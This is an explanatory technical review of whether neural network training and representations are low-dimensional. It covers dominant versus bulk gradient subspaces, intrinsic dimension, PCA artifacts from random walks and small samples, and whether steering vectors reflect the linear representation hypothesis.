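In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in the dominant subspace of several image classifiers. The share started small and rose close to 1 early in training. The subspace then changed little over hundreds of steps, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors soon changed substantially. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) also finds that the top subspace stabilises. This subspace is closely aligned with the directions in which the gradient varies most, so the gradient is noisiest along the directions in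 which the loss is sharpest.

Gur-Ari and colleagues reasoned that a step $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size, changes the loss by about $-\eta\|g\|^2$, so if nearly all of $g$ is in the dominant subspace, dropping the rest should make little difference. They concluded that learning "may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace". Their argument leaves out the curvature term, $\tfrac12\eta^2g^\top Hg$, which matters most in the dominant directions.

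### Training in one subspace at a time

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, tested the idea directly. They trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 pictures and a transformer on film reviews. All three learned by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Once the dominant part of the gradient averaged more than 0.95 of its length, they switched to one of two rules:

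$$\theta\to\theta-\eta Pg\quad\text{(dominant only)},\qquad \theta\to\theta-\eta(I-P)g\quad\text{(bulk only)}.$$

Here $P$ projects onto the dominant subspace, which they recomputed at every step.

The loss stopped falling with dominant-only updates. Bulk-only updates reduced it about as fast as ordinary training did, even though they leave out most of the gradient. When the dominant part has 0.95 of the gradient's length, the bulk part has only 0.31.

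The networks still had more than fine adjustments to learn at the switch, since the convolutional network had reached a training accuracy of only 53%, and the transformer 69% on a task with two classes. The tests used small networks and small datasets of at most 5,000 examples, and they compared training loss, not accuracy on new data.

### A valley with two parameters

Song and colleagues reproduced the effect with a loss that has only two parameters:

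$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12(1000x^2+y^2).$$

The eigenvalues of its Hessian are 1000 along $x$ and 1 along $y$, so $x$ is the dominant direction and $y$ is the bulk. To imitate random batches, they add $100xy$ to the loss or subtract it, choosing at random at each step. With a step size of 0.0001, each update is

$$x\to0.9x\mp0.01y,\qquad y\to0.9999y\mp0.01x.$$

Every step brings $x$ a tenth of the way to zero, but the noise pushes it up or down by $0.01y$. The variance $v$ of $x$ settles where $v=0.81v+0.0001y^2$, which gives $v=0.000526y^2$, so $x$ is typically about 0.023 times $y$. The gradient is $1000x$, or about $23y$, along the first direction and $y$ along the second. More than 99% of the gradient's squared length therefore lies along the first direction.

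The average effect of one step on the loss is very different:

| Direction | Typical gradient | Reduction from moving downhill | Increase from the curvature term | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (dominant) | $23y$ | $0.0526y^2$ | $0.0526y^2$ | 0 |
| $y$ (bulk) | $y$ | $0.0001y^2$ | $0.00000003y^2$ | $-0.0001y^2$ |

Along $x$, the noise undoes all the progress. The reduction along $y$ is about 500 times smaller but accumulates, halving $y$ roughly every 6,900 steps. Updates restricted to the dominant direction never change $y$, so the loss stays near $0.76y^2$. The loss surface is like a narrow valley, with steep walls along $x$ and a gently sloping floor along $y$. Noise keeps pushing the weights a little way up the walls, where the gradient points mostly back across the valley, but lasting progress is along the floor.

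The example describes bulk-only training less well. In the example, bulk-only updates leave $x$ unchanged after the switch, so the loss would eventually stall at about a third of its value. Bulk-only training did not stall like this in the three networks.

If noise causes the alignment, removing the noise should remove the alignment. In the example, the gradient at $(1,1)$ is 1,000 times as large along $x$ as along $y$, but after 66 steps without noise, the $x$ component is smaller than the $y$ component. Song and colleagues saw this too in the digit network. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step, the dominant share of the gradient quickly fell to nearly zero. It returned to nearly 1 when they switched from full-batch descent to SGD.

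Large steps can have the same effect as noise. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on a quadratic loss multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. If $\lambda$ is more than $2/\eta$, the weights overshoot by more each time. With large steps, networks often train close to this threshold, called the edge of stability, and bounce between the valley walls even without noise. The gradient is again mostly in the dominant subspace, and dominant-only updates again fail while bulk-only updates work.

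### Later work on the two subspaces

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, whose co-authors include Song, worked out the theory for quadratic losses. Suppose updates use only a set $S$ of eigenvectors. The expected loss then falls if and only if the step size is below

$$\eta_S=\frac{2\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_i^2c_i^2}{\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_i^3c_i^2+\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_i\kappa_i^2},$$

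where $c_i$ is the distance from the minimum along eigenvector $i$ and $\kappa_i^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise along it. In the two-parameter example, with $x$ at its typical size, the limit is 0.0001 for the dominant direction and about 0.32 for the bulk. Any step size between the two raises the expected loss in the dominant direction and lowers it in the bulk. Deng and colleagues prove that such a range exists at almost any degree of alignment if the gap between the large and small eigenvalues is wide enough. That proof assumes that the dominant directions are a fixed share of all directions, which is unlike having ten out of a million.

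Although the bulk drives the fall in training loss, the dominant part of the gradient helps keep training stable and may improve performance on new data. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) trained small networks with bulk-only updates from the start. Accuracy was often close to that of SGD at modest step sizes, but training often became unstable at larger ones because the sharpest eigenvalues kept growing instead of levelling off. Updates that mixed the two parts reached a lower training loss when they gave more weight to the bulk, but the best test accuracy came from giving relatively more weight to the dominant part.

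Zhou and colleagues used the distinction to speed up training. Tripling only the bulk part of each update made a small transformer learn faster, whereas tripling the whole update made training diverge. When they halved the dominant part and quadrupled the bulk part, an image classifier needed 50 passes through the data, instead of the usual 200, to reach the same accuracy. A version that needs less computation pretrained language models with 72 and 134 million parameters roughly twice as fast as the standard optimiser AdamW.

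The version that uses less compute finds the dominant subspace by running principal component analysis on recent updates. This works because updates swing back and forth most strongly along the sharp directions. The leading components of updates from a short stretch of training can therefore be the directions that contribute least to lasting progress.

Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on, already favours the bulk to some extent. Song and colleagues compared how far each optimiser moved the weights in each subspace, relative to the size of the gradient there. For plain gradient descent, the ratio was 0.01 in both subspaces. For Adam with momentum, it averaged 2.66 in the bulk and 0.0004 in the dominant subspace.

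Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, found the same result when several copies of a network train separately and periodically average their weights. Training stalled when updates were confined to the dominant directions, but not when they were confined to the bulk. The copies' weights differed most along the sharp directions, as one would expect if noise pushes each copy up the valley walls separately.

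### Training in random subspaces

None of this shows that learning needs a great many directions. In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues restricted training to a random subspace, writing the weights as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $d$ columns, and training adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $z$. The smallest $d$ that gives nearly normal performance is called the task's intrinsic dimension. For the digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, it was in the hundreds or low thousands, according to Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*.

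A random subspace can work because an oversized network has many solutions. Suppose a network has three weights and its solutions form a plane. Almost any line through the starting point will cross that plane, so one adjustable number is enough. In general, if the solutions form an $s$-dimensional flat surface in a $D$-dimensional space, a random subspace needs about $D-s$ dimensions to cross it. An intrinsic dimension of 1,000 in a network with 200,000 weights therefore suggests that the solutions form a surface with about 199,000 dimensions.

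This is a different kind of low dimension from the one principal component analysis finds, because almost any 1,000 directions would work. It is also compatible with the projection experiments, because on average only 10/200,000 of a random direction's squared length lies in a ten-dimensional dominant subspace. Training in a random subspace therefore takes place almost entirely in the bulk.

A carefully chosen subspace can be much smaller. Song and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Tao Li and colleagues, who trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 in only 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. However, they computed those dimensions from the path of a training run, so finding them depended on ordinary training. Once a network has been trained, even one dimension is enough, because the straight line from its starting weights to its final weights contains a solution. A small subspace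 is therefore much stronger evidence that learning needs few directions if researchers can choose it without first training the network.

### Fine-tuning with thirteen parameters

In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the idea of intrinsic dimension to the fine-tuning of pretrained language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which produced the adapters that Kaushik and colleagues compared, followed in 2021. LoRA doesn't confine the change in a weight matrix to a fixed subspace, because rank-1 matrices together span the whole space. Even the smallest standard adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million parameters.

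Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They changed each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top,$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the leading part of the singular value decomposition of $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices can share. With 13 such numbers in total, every possible update lies in a fixed subspace of 13 dimensions, chosen before training begins.

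Morris and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion parameters on school-level maths problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. They suggest that supervised training makes the model store many irrelevant details of the solutions, whereas a reward carries little information beyond whether the answer was right.

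The gain from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much the model learned. In another comparison in the same paper, the untrained model scored 88.2% on these problems, and training 13 parameters raised that to 91.8%. The results on a wider set of six maths benchmarks are more convincing. The average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

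This is strong evidence that a few directions can be enough to change what a pretrained model does. But Qwen could already do much of the mathematics, and Morris and colleagues mention that it may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models also needed smaller updates, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly draws out existing abilities. The experiment doesn't show how many directions the model needed to acquire those abilities.

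### Few directions at each step

The Hessian's eigenvectors can also be chosen differently. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (AliAhmad and Shukla, 2026) ranks them by how much of the gradient lies along each, and keeps enough to hold a set share of the gradient's squared length, such as 95%. The method was tested on small networks that learn to solve the equations of physics.

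On one equation, a network with 1,981 parameters trained using a median of 10 to 16 directions per step and reached errors comparable to unrestricted training with the same kind of optimiser. It took many more steps and ended with a higher training loss. In a related test with plain gradient descent, the chosen directions came from both the sharpest and the nearly flat ends of the spectrum.

Choosing directions by the gradient can fail because, as the projection experiments showed, the gradient may point mostly across the valley. In one run with a fixed step size, only the sharpest eigenvector remained selected after a spike in the loss, and training made little further progress. Checking that each step lowered the loss prevented this.

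AliAhmad and Shukla also rebuild the subspace at every step, so their count is not comparable with the 13 fixed directions in Qwen. Ordinary gradient descent moves along one direction per step, the gradient, but that direction changes, so over thousands of steps the path can extend into many dimensions.

### Directions that training leaves alone

Belrose and Scherlis measured how a small change in a model's starting weights affects its final weights over a whole training run. The training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights. Its singular values measure how much training stretches or shrinks a small initial difference.

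For a network with 4,810 parameters that recognised handwritten digits, about 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1. Training left differences along the corresponding directions almost unchanged. Belrose and Scherlis call these directions the bulk, which is different from the Hessian's bulk. Changing the trained weights along them had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary digits, but it did affect predictions for random noise. When they restricted training to the bulk, the network could not learn until they allowed about 4,000 dimensions, many of which must have been outside the bulk.

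Adding a third parameter $z$ that has no effect on the loss to the two-parameter valley shows how the Hessian's bulk differs from the Jacobian's. The Hessian's bulk contains both $y$ and $z$, because the loss is flat along both compared with $x$. The Jacobian's bulk contains only $z$, because noiseless training shrinks an initial difference in $y$ to less than 1% of its size after 50,000 steps but leaves a difference in $z$ unchanged. Training along $x$ alone fails because the progress is along $y$, and training along $z$ alone fails because $z$ doesn't affect the loss. A random subspace of a large network can succeed because it includes enough directions like $y$.

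Learning can therefore succeed in a small subspace other than the one of sharpest curvature. In the digit network, about 1,800 directions lay outside the Jacobian's bulk, but the network learned well with only the 300 or so along which training shrank initial differences most. On a quadratic loss, these would be the 300 sharpest directions, so the ten-dimensional dominant subspace may have failed partly because it was too small. The comparison is only suggestive, since a real network's Hessian changes during training. Repeating the measurement on a language model would take a very large amount of computation, since computing the singular values alone took hundreds of CPU-days for a network with only 61,706 parameters.

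## Low-dimensional pictures that the analysis itself produces

Researchers sometimes visualize a training run by saving the network's weights at many points, running PCA on the saved copies and plotting the first two components. The plot usually shows a smooth curve, and the two components account for most of the variance. A random walk, in which every step goes in a new random direction, gives almost the same picture, so the plot doesn't by itself show that training is a simple process in very few dimensions.

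### Random walks

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out the PCA spectrum of a random walk with $n$ steps in a space of many more than $n$ dimensions. In such a space, independent random steps are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between the positions at times $s$ and $t$ is therefore proportional to $|s-t|$, whichever directions the steps took. The eigenvalues in PCA depend only on the distances between points, so all such walks have nearly the same spectrum.

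A walk of two steps is small enough to check by hand. If it goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, PC1 holds 75% of the variance and runs along the diagonal from start to finish. Along PC2, the walk goes out and comes back. With three perpendicular steps, PC1's share is 68%, and for long walks it levels off at 61%. In a long walk, component $k$ holds a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

which is 60.8% for PC1, 15.2% for PC2 and 6.8% for PC3. Twelve components hold 95%, even if the walk took a thousand steps in a thousand perpendicular directions. PC1 is so large because unrelated steps still carry the walk away from its start, so early positions are far from late ones.

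The walk's position along component $k$ at time $t$ is proportional to $\frac1k\cos(\pi kt/n)$, so it moves from one end of PC1 to the other once while going out and back along PC2. Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola, because $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$. Plotting higher components gives more elaborate Lissajous curves. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the walk followed the predicted curves closely. The steps need not be equally likely in all directions, as long as they cover many more directions than the walk has steps.

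The same thing can happen inside a transformer, where each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A plot of activations from layer to layer may seem to show one property that grows steadily with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* (2025) warns that people have interpreted such plots as two real behaviours, although a random walk produces both patterns. Its author had similarly mistaken the curve for a sign that a sampling algorithm was drifting in a hidden direction.

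Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared the random walk with real training. They trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps and recorded every step in three stretches of 1,500. The plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that PC1 held more of the variance, especially at the end of training. A random walk with a steady drift also looks like this, because PC1 picks up the drift and the other components look like those of an ordinary walk. A simpler linear classifier began with more directed movement, but by the middle of training it behaved more like a random walk that is continually pulled back towards a minimum.

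ResNet-50-v2 reached 71% accuracy on new pictures, so it was certainly learning, but the smooth curve is not evidence of that. PCA also doesn't necessarily find the directions in which learning happens. In a valley with steep walls and a flat floor, a random walk keeps spreading along the flat directions, but the pull towards the minimum soon limits its spread along the steep ones. PCA of the positions therefore favours flat directions, while PCA of the updates favours steep ones, as in the method Zhou and colleagues used to speed up training.

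### Waves from smooth or shifted data

PCA also produces waves from data in which neighbouring values are similar. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed this for signals that are smooth in time or space, and for signals with the same shape that start at different times. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording point out that quite different datasets can therefore have similar components, which makes it hard to say what any one component means.

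Konstantin (2012) repeats each of 50 random numbers five times to make a list of 250, then makes 1,000 copies of the list, each shifted by a random amount. The principal components of the copies are sine and cosine waves, although the original list was random.

The shifting causes this by making the covariance between two positions depend only on the distance between them. For four positions in a ring, the covariance matrix might be

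$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0\\0&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above shifted by one place. The matrix leaves $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$ unchanged, so both are eigenvectors. They are a cosine and a sine sampled every quarter turn. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) explains the random-walk curves in much the same way, since the similarity between two points on a path depends mostly on how many steps separate them. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar result for physical systems that look the same from every site of a grid.

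PCA will put the days of the week on a circle if the similarity between two days' activations depends only on how far apart they are in the week, and neighbouring days are the most similar. The circle that Engels and colleagues found could have arisen this way. It would then correctly describe the similarities, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the circle to calculate. The evidence that the model does so came from moving activations around the circle and watching the answers change.

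### Too few points

Two points always lie on a line, and three always lie in a plane. In general, $K$ points span at most $K-1$ dimensions after centring, however many coordinates each point has. Some studies average many activations into one vector per category and then run PCA on the averages. With only a few categories, PCA can find only a few dimensions, even if the original activations vary in many more.

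In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between external tools, such as a weather service or a calendar. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over two or three example requests. With 15 tools in Gemma 3 4B, ten principal components held 92.5% of the variance among these averages. The activation space has 2,560 dimensions, but PCA on 15 points can find at most 14 components, and 15 random points need about 13 to reach 90%.

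The gap was much wider with more tools. In Gemma, 500 real tools required 57 components to capture 90% of the variance, whereas 500 random points would require 392. The number of points can't explain a difference this large.

It still doesn't show that there is a small space specific to tools. All the prompts contained the same long list of tools, and random points share nothing like that. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the list and replaced the requests with questions that needed no tool. The table shows how many components account for 90% of the variance in each case.

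| Model | 200 tools | 200 other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 36 | 39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84 | 11 |

Random points in Gemma 3 4B's space would need about 167 dimensions, so both kinds of request look low-dimensional in that model. In two of the four models, the tools take up more dimensions than the other subjects. We therefore can't tell from the spectrum whether a model has a special subspace for tools. Wu and colleagues use PCA only as an illustration and base their conclusions on steering.

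### Unequal eigenvalues from pure noise

Suppose we measure 1,000 independent variables, each with a true variance of 1. Every direction then has the same variance, so there is no structure to find. But the covariance matrix we estimate from a finite sample will have unequal eigenvalues, because some directions happen to vary more in that sample, and PCA puts those first.

For $p$ variables and $n$ samples, when both are large, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that the eigenvalues of such noise lie between

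$$\left(1-\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2.$$

With 4,000 samples of the 1,000 variables, the limits are 0.25 and 2.25. The largest eigenvalue is therefore about nine times the smallest, although the true eigenvalues are all equal. With 100,000 samples, the limits narrow to 0.81 and 1.21.

The upper limit gives a rough test, because an eigenvalue well above it is unlikely to be noise of this kind. But the test can miss real structure. With 4,000 samples, a direction whose true variance is 1.3 would not stand out from the noise, because only a variance above 1.5 produces an eigenvalue beyond the limit. Activations also differ from the noise in the formula. Their coordinates have unequal variances, and tokens from the same text are not independent, so a million tokens contain less information than a million independent samples would.

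### What the prompts allow to vary

PCA can find only differences that the data contain, so the choice of prompts limits the result, as the choice of roles limits the persona space of Lu and colleagues. In the tool experiments on Gemma 3 4B, for example, it took 57 components to capture 90% of the variance among 500 tools drawn evenly from 49 subject areas. The number fell to 30 when Wu and colleagues gave priority to tools with different name prefixes within each area. For 500 tools from a single area, it was 32 in finance, 11 in sports and 5 in entertainment.

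The number of components also depended on the length of the prompt. As the list grew from 500 tools to 1,000, the number fell from 57 to 22, although there were more tools to tell apart. When Wu and colleagues left out the descriptions, which made the prompt much shorter, a list of 2,000 tools needed 122 components. The drop from 57 to 22 probably reflects how this small model handles long prompts. A count of dimensions therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model, and can differ several-fold between sets of prompts.

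### Choosing a control

Each of these effects needs a different comparison.

| Possible cause of the result | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| The points lie along a path | A random walk with steps of the same sizes |
| The data are smooth or shifted | Artificial data with the same smoothness and no other structure |
| There are few points | The same number of random points |
| There are few samples | Shuffled data, or new data from the same source |
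| The prompts share a format or subject | Prompts that differ only in the property under study |
| The text or the architecture produces the pattern | An untrained network that reads the same text |

The comparison with untrained networks showed, for instance, that training creates the dominant PC1 that Delisle and Tan studied.

Shuffling tests need care when the data are a path over time. SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, recommends parallel analysis among other ways to choose the number of components. A common version shuffles each column separately, which destroys the correlations between columns. It then keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than those of the shuffled data. A reader of *the purposeful drunkard* suggested a similar test for random walks. But shuffling each coordinate over time also destroys the smoothness of the path,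 so a pure random walk would pass easily. Shuffling whole rows changes nothing, because PCA ignores their order. A better test for a path is to flip the signs of its steps at random and add them up again, which removes any steady drift but still leaves a walk.

Shuffling columns also gives results that depend on the model's axes. Suppose a massive activation gives one coordinate 95% of the total variance. That coordinate keeps its variance after shuffling, so PC1 looks no larger than expected by chance. In a rotated copy of the model, the variance would be spread over many coordinates, and PC1 would look highly significant.

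A simpler check is to measure the variance along the same direction in new data. In the noise example with 4,000 samples, PC1 appears to have a variance of about 2.25, but in a fresh sample the variance along that direction would be about 1. Repeating the analysis with other random seeds or other subsets of the data also helps. This showed that the second emotion component in Hollowell's replication was unstable.

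A component is more convincing if it predicts something that wasn't used to find it, but the prediction needs a baseline. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from simulated airline customer-service conversations to predict which tool a model was about to call. The classifiers were right 61% to 89% of the time, compared with 8% to 25% after shuffling the training labels and 18% to 42% with random numbers in place of the activations. They also used the activations to rank tool calls by their risk of being wrong. A randomly chosen wrong call ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one 74% to 79% of the time, but most of this success came from a quirk of the benchmark. Checking whether a list had two or more tools with example requests scored 72% to 75% without using the activations.

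### Findings that survive the controls

Of these effects, neither the number of points nor sampling noise can explain the role study's low-dimensional result. In Gemma 2 27B, four components held 70% of the variance among 448 role vectors, whereas 448 random points in a space of that size would need about 250 components to reach the same share. PC1 also recurred across models, which neither effect would explain. The first emotion component recurred too, and it held 26% of the variance, compared with about 1% for random points.

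When Mao and colleagues compared many image classifiers, three axes accounted for 76% of the explained stress. Three axes would account for 92% in a single long random walk, so the figure doesn't show that networks follow a simple path during training. But random walks would not explain why so many networks follow similar paths. If ten networks took independent random walks from the same start, PC1 of their combined positions would hold only about 9% of the variance. Mao and colleagues also varied the random seed, started some networks from random labels and later tested axes computed from linear networks alone. The shared path is therefore a real finding, although its low dimension is partly what PCA would find in any path.

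A curve that resembles a random walk can also carry information. In the discussion of *the purposeful drunkard*, one researcher reported that when a network learns in stages, the turning point of PC2 tends to fall at the midpoint of the network's development, even if that is far from the middle of the training run. The researcher had proved only part of this claim, but comparing the turning point with a separate measure of learning could test it.

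Kaushik and colleagues ran some of the necessary controls for their universal subspace of weights, including tests on left-out models, but none resolves the objection that their fine-tuned models share a starting point.

The role study would benefit from a further test like the matched prompts in the tool experiments. The test would replace the 275 roles with 275 instructions that change something else, such as the subject or format of the answer, and keep the same questions and averaging. If four components again held 70% of the variance, the small number of components in the role study would be little evidence of anything specific to character.

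## What steering along a direction proves

A direction that survives these controls still only describes how a model's activations differ. Researchers usually want to know whether the model uses that direction, and their main evidence is steering, which pushes the activations along it. Barez and colleagues object that the push may work through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

### The linear representation hypothesis

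The inference from steering usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), divides it into two parts:

- **Composition as addition.** A network represents the presence of a feature by adding that feature's vector to the activation.
- **Intensity as scaling.** The stronger a feature is, or the more likely it is to be present, the longer the vector that the network adds.

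*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates addition with two concepts. If the vector for "dogs" is $(2.0,\,-0.3)$ and the vector for "jump" is $(0.6,\,1.8)$, then the vector for "dogs jump" is their sum, $(2.6,\,1.5)$. By the scaling rule, the vector for a passage that only hints at dogs might include half the "dogs" vector, $(1.0,\,-0.15)$.

Together, the two rules predict the effects of steering. If an activation is $h=\sum_i f_iv_i$, adding $\alpha v_1$ raises the strength of feature 1 by $\alpha$ and leaves the others unchanged. A larger $\alpha$ should produce more of the same property, and adding two vectors should produce both properties.

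Features can obey the rules of addition and scaling without being one-dimensional. The circle of weekdays obeys both if the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the strength of the feature. Olah thinks interpretability research could easily adapt to such features, but that if addition and scaling failed, even basic questions about how to understand a network's weights would be open again. Olah also warns that when a shape looks clean in the first few principal components, the remaining components shouldn't all be treated as noise, because the network may need them to keep neighbouring points apart.

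There is good evidence for the hypothesis, much of it from probes, which are classifiers that read a property from an activation by computing $w^\top h+b$. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes probes that recover places and dates, and one that separates true statements from false ones across many subjects. The steering experiments with characters and emotions also support the hypothesis, and the side effects Kozlowski and Boutyline found when steering words are roughly what addition predicts.

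A probe and a steering vector are different things, though. *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on the theory, separates three meanings of "linear": the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", a probe can read the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Nothing obvious connects them. The connection proposed in the talk starts from the model's last step. If $h$ is the final activation and $u_a$ is the output vector for token $a$, then

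$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}=h^\top(u_a-u_b).$$

The difference $u_a-u_b$ therefore works as a probe, and adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes the log odds by exactly $\alpha v^\top(u_a-u_b)$. The probe and the best steering vector may still point in different directions. They coincide under an inner product chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. The ordinary inner product generally doesn't make them perpendicular.

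At the last step, scaling and addition hold for the log odds by construction. But most steering takes place in the middle layers, where many nonlinear steps remain and neither is guaranteed.

The hypothesis is also hard to test because people state it in many ways. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether the usual formulation is falsifiable. Olah's two rules, however, are specific enough for an experiment to contradict.

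### One vector for four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports two such experiments on common language models. Gradient descent adjusted the steering vectors to make the desired responses more probable, with a penalty for other changes to the model's predictions. One of the four tasks was to respond with negative sentiment.

In one experiment, a single vector $v$ steered the model towards each of the four tasks, depending on the strength used. Adding $\alpha_1v$ produced only the first behaviour, adding $\alpha_2v$ produced only the second, and so on. If scaling a vector changed only the intensity of a behaviour, the four strengths would have produced different amounts of the same behaviour.

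In the other experiment, $v_1$ steered the model towards one task and $v_2$ towards another, but $v_1+v_2$ steered it towards a third task unrelated to either. If behaviours combined when their vectors were added, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

A few neurons are enough to produce both effects. Let $r(z)=\max(z,0)$ be the ReLU function, and let $\alpha$ be the activation's position along $v$. The combination

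$$r(\alpha-1)-2r(\alpha-2)+r(\alpha-3)$$

is zero up to $\alpha=1$, rises to 1 at $\alpha=2$, and is zero again from $\alpha=3$ onwards. Three neurons can therefore trigger a behaviour only at strengths near 2, and three others could trigger a different behaviour near 4. For addition, let $a$ and $b$ be the positions along $v_1$ and $v_2$, and suppose that three neurons each trigger one behaviour:

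| Push | $r(a-b)$ | $r(b-a)$ | $r(a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $v_2$ alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $v_1+v_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hewitt's models need not work in this way, but the example shows that ordinary network parts can break both rules.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. An optimiser with thousands of numbers to adjust can find odd vectors that the model never produces by itself, so their existence doesn't tell us how the model's own features behave. Hewitt replies that averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd too, that vectors from gradient descent steer better than differences in means, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely. Hewitt allows that a suitable definition may exist.

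The objection seems right about the model's own features, but it implies that successful steering is not enough to show that a direction is a feature. If only natural directions count as features, we also need evidence that ordinary inputs move the activations along the direction, and by similar amounts.

The experiments don't show that all directions behave like this. Hewitt accepts that some may be truly linear and that linear methods often work well, but objects to assuming linearity without testing it.

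### Good steering vectors that may not be the model's own

Vectors built in more ordinary ways can also steer well without clearly matching anything in the model. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, examines how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved the mathematics of a small Qwen model that tended to repeat itself endlessly. Astra edited the weights directly, but the edit was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended on the current activation. Astra computed this direction from short artificial texts with and without repetition. A direction computed from Qwen's real outputs worked substantially less well.

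So the direction that best changed the behaviour came from artificial pairs rather than from the model's own failures. This may only be because artificial pairs isolate repetition more cleanly, and so give a better estimate of a direction that Qwen does use. The improvement in Qwen's mathematics doesn't show whether this explanation is right.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether a steering vector for a concept contains the model's representation of that concept. If it does, an SAE should split the vector into features that include the one for the concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the right feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance. The SAE could be at fault, since SAEs are incomplete and unstable. Either way, a vector's name and its success at steering are poor guides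 to what an SAE will find in it.

A steering vector for a concept can work on one input and fail on the next, as Gao (2026) notes in slides for *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*. Gao suggests that success also depends on where the activation lies in the plane perpendicular to the steering axis, where some sectors are sensitive and others are not. According to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering works better when the differences between positive and negative training examples point in similar directions, and when the two groups are well separated. The first condition mildly supports the linear view, and researchers can check both before they steer.

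### Reading a direction and using it

A probe can read a property from a direction that has little effect on the model's answer. Suppose a persona moves an activation by the same amount $s$ along two perpendicular directions with coordinates $t$ and $u$, so that $t=u=s$, and the model's answer depends on $0.1t+0.9u$. A probe that reads $t$ will predict the answer perfectly as $s$ varies, but holding $t$ at its normal value will remove only 10% of the persona's effect.

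Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found something similar in Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. When Ghosh asked the models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, they affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true", as if the models had come to believe the answers. But when Ghosh removed the truth directions, the effect of the persona fell by only 0% to 13%.

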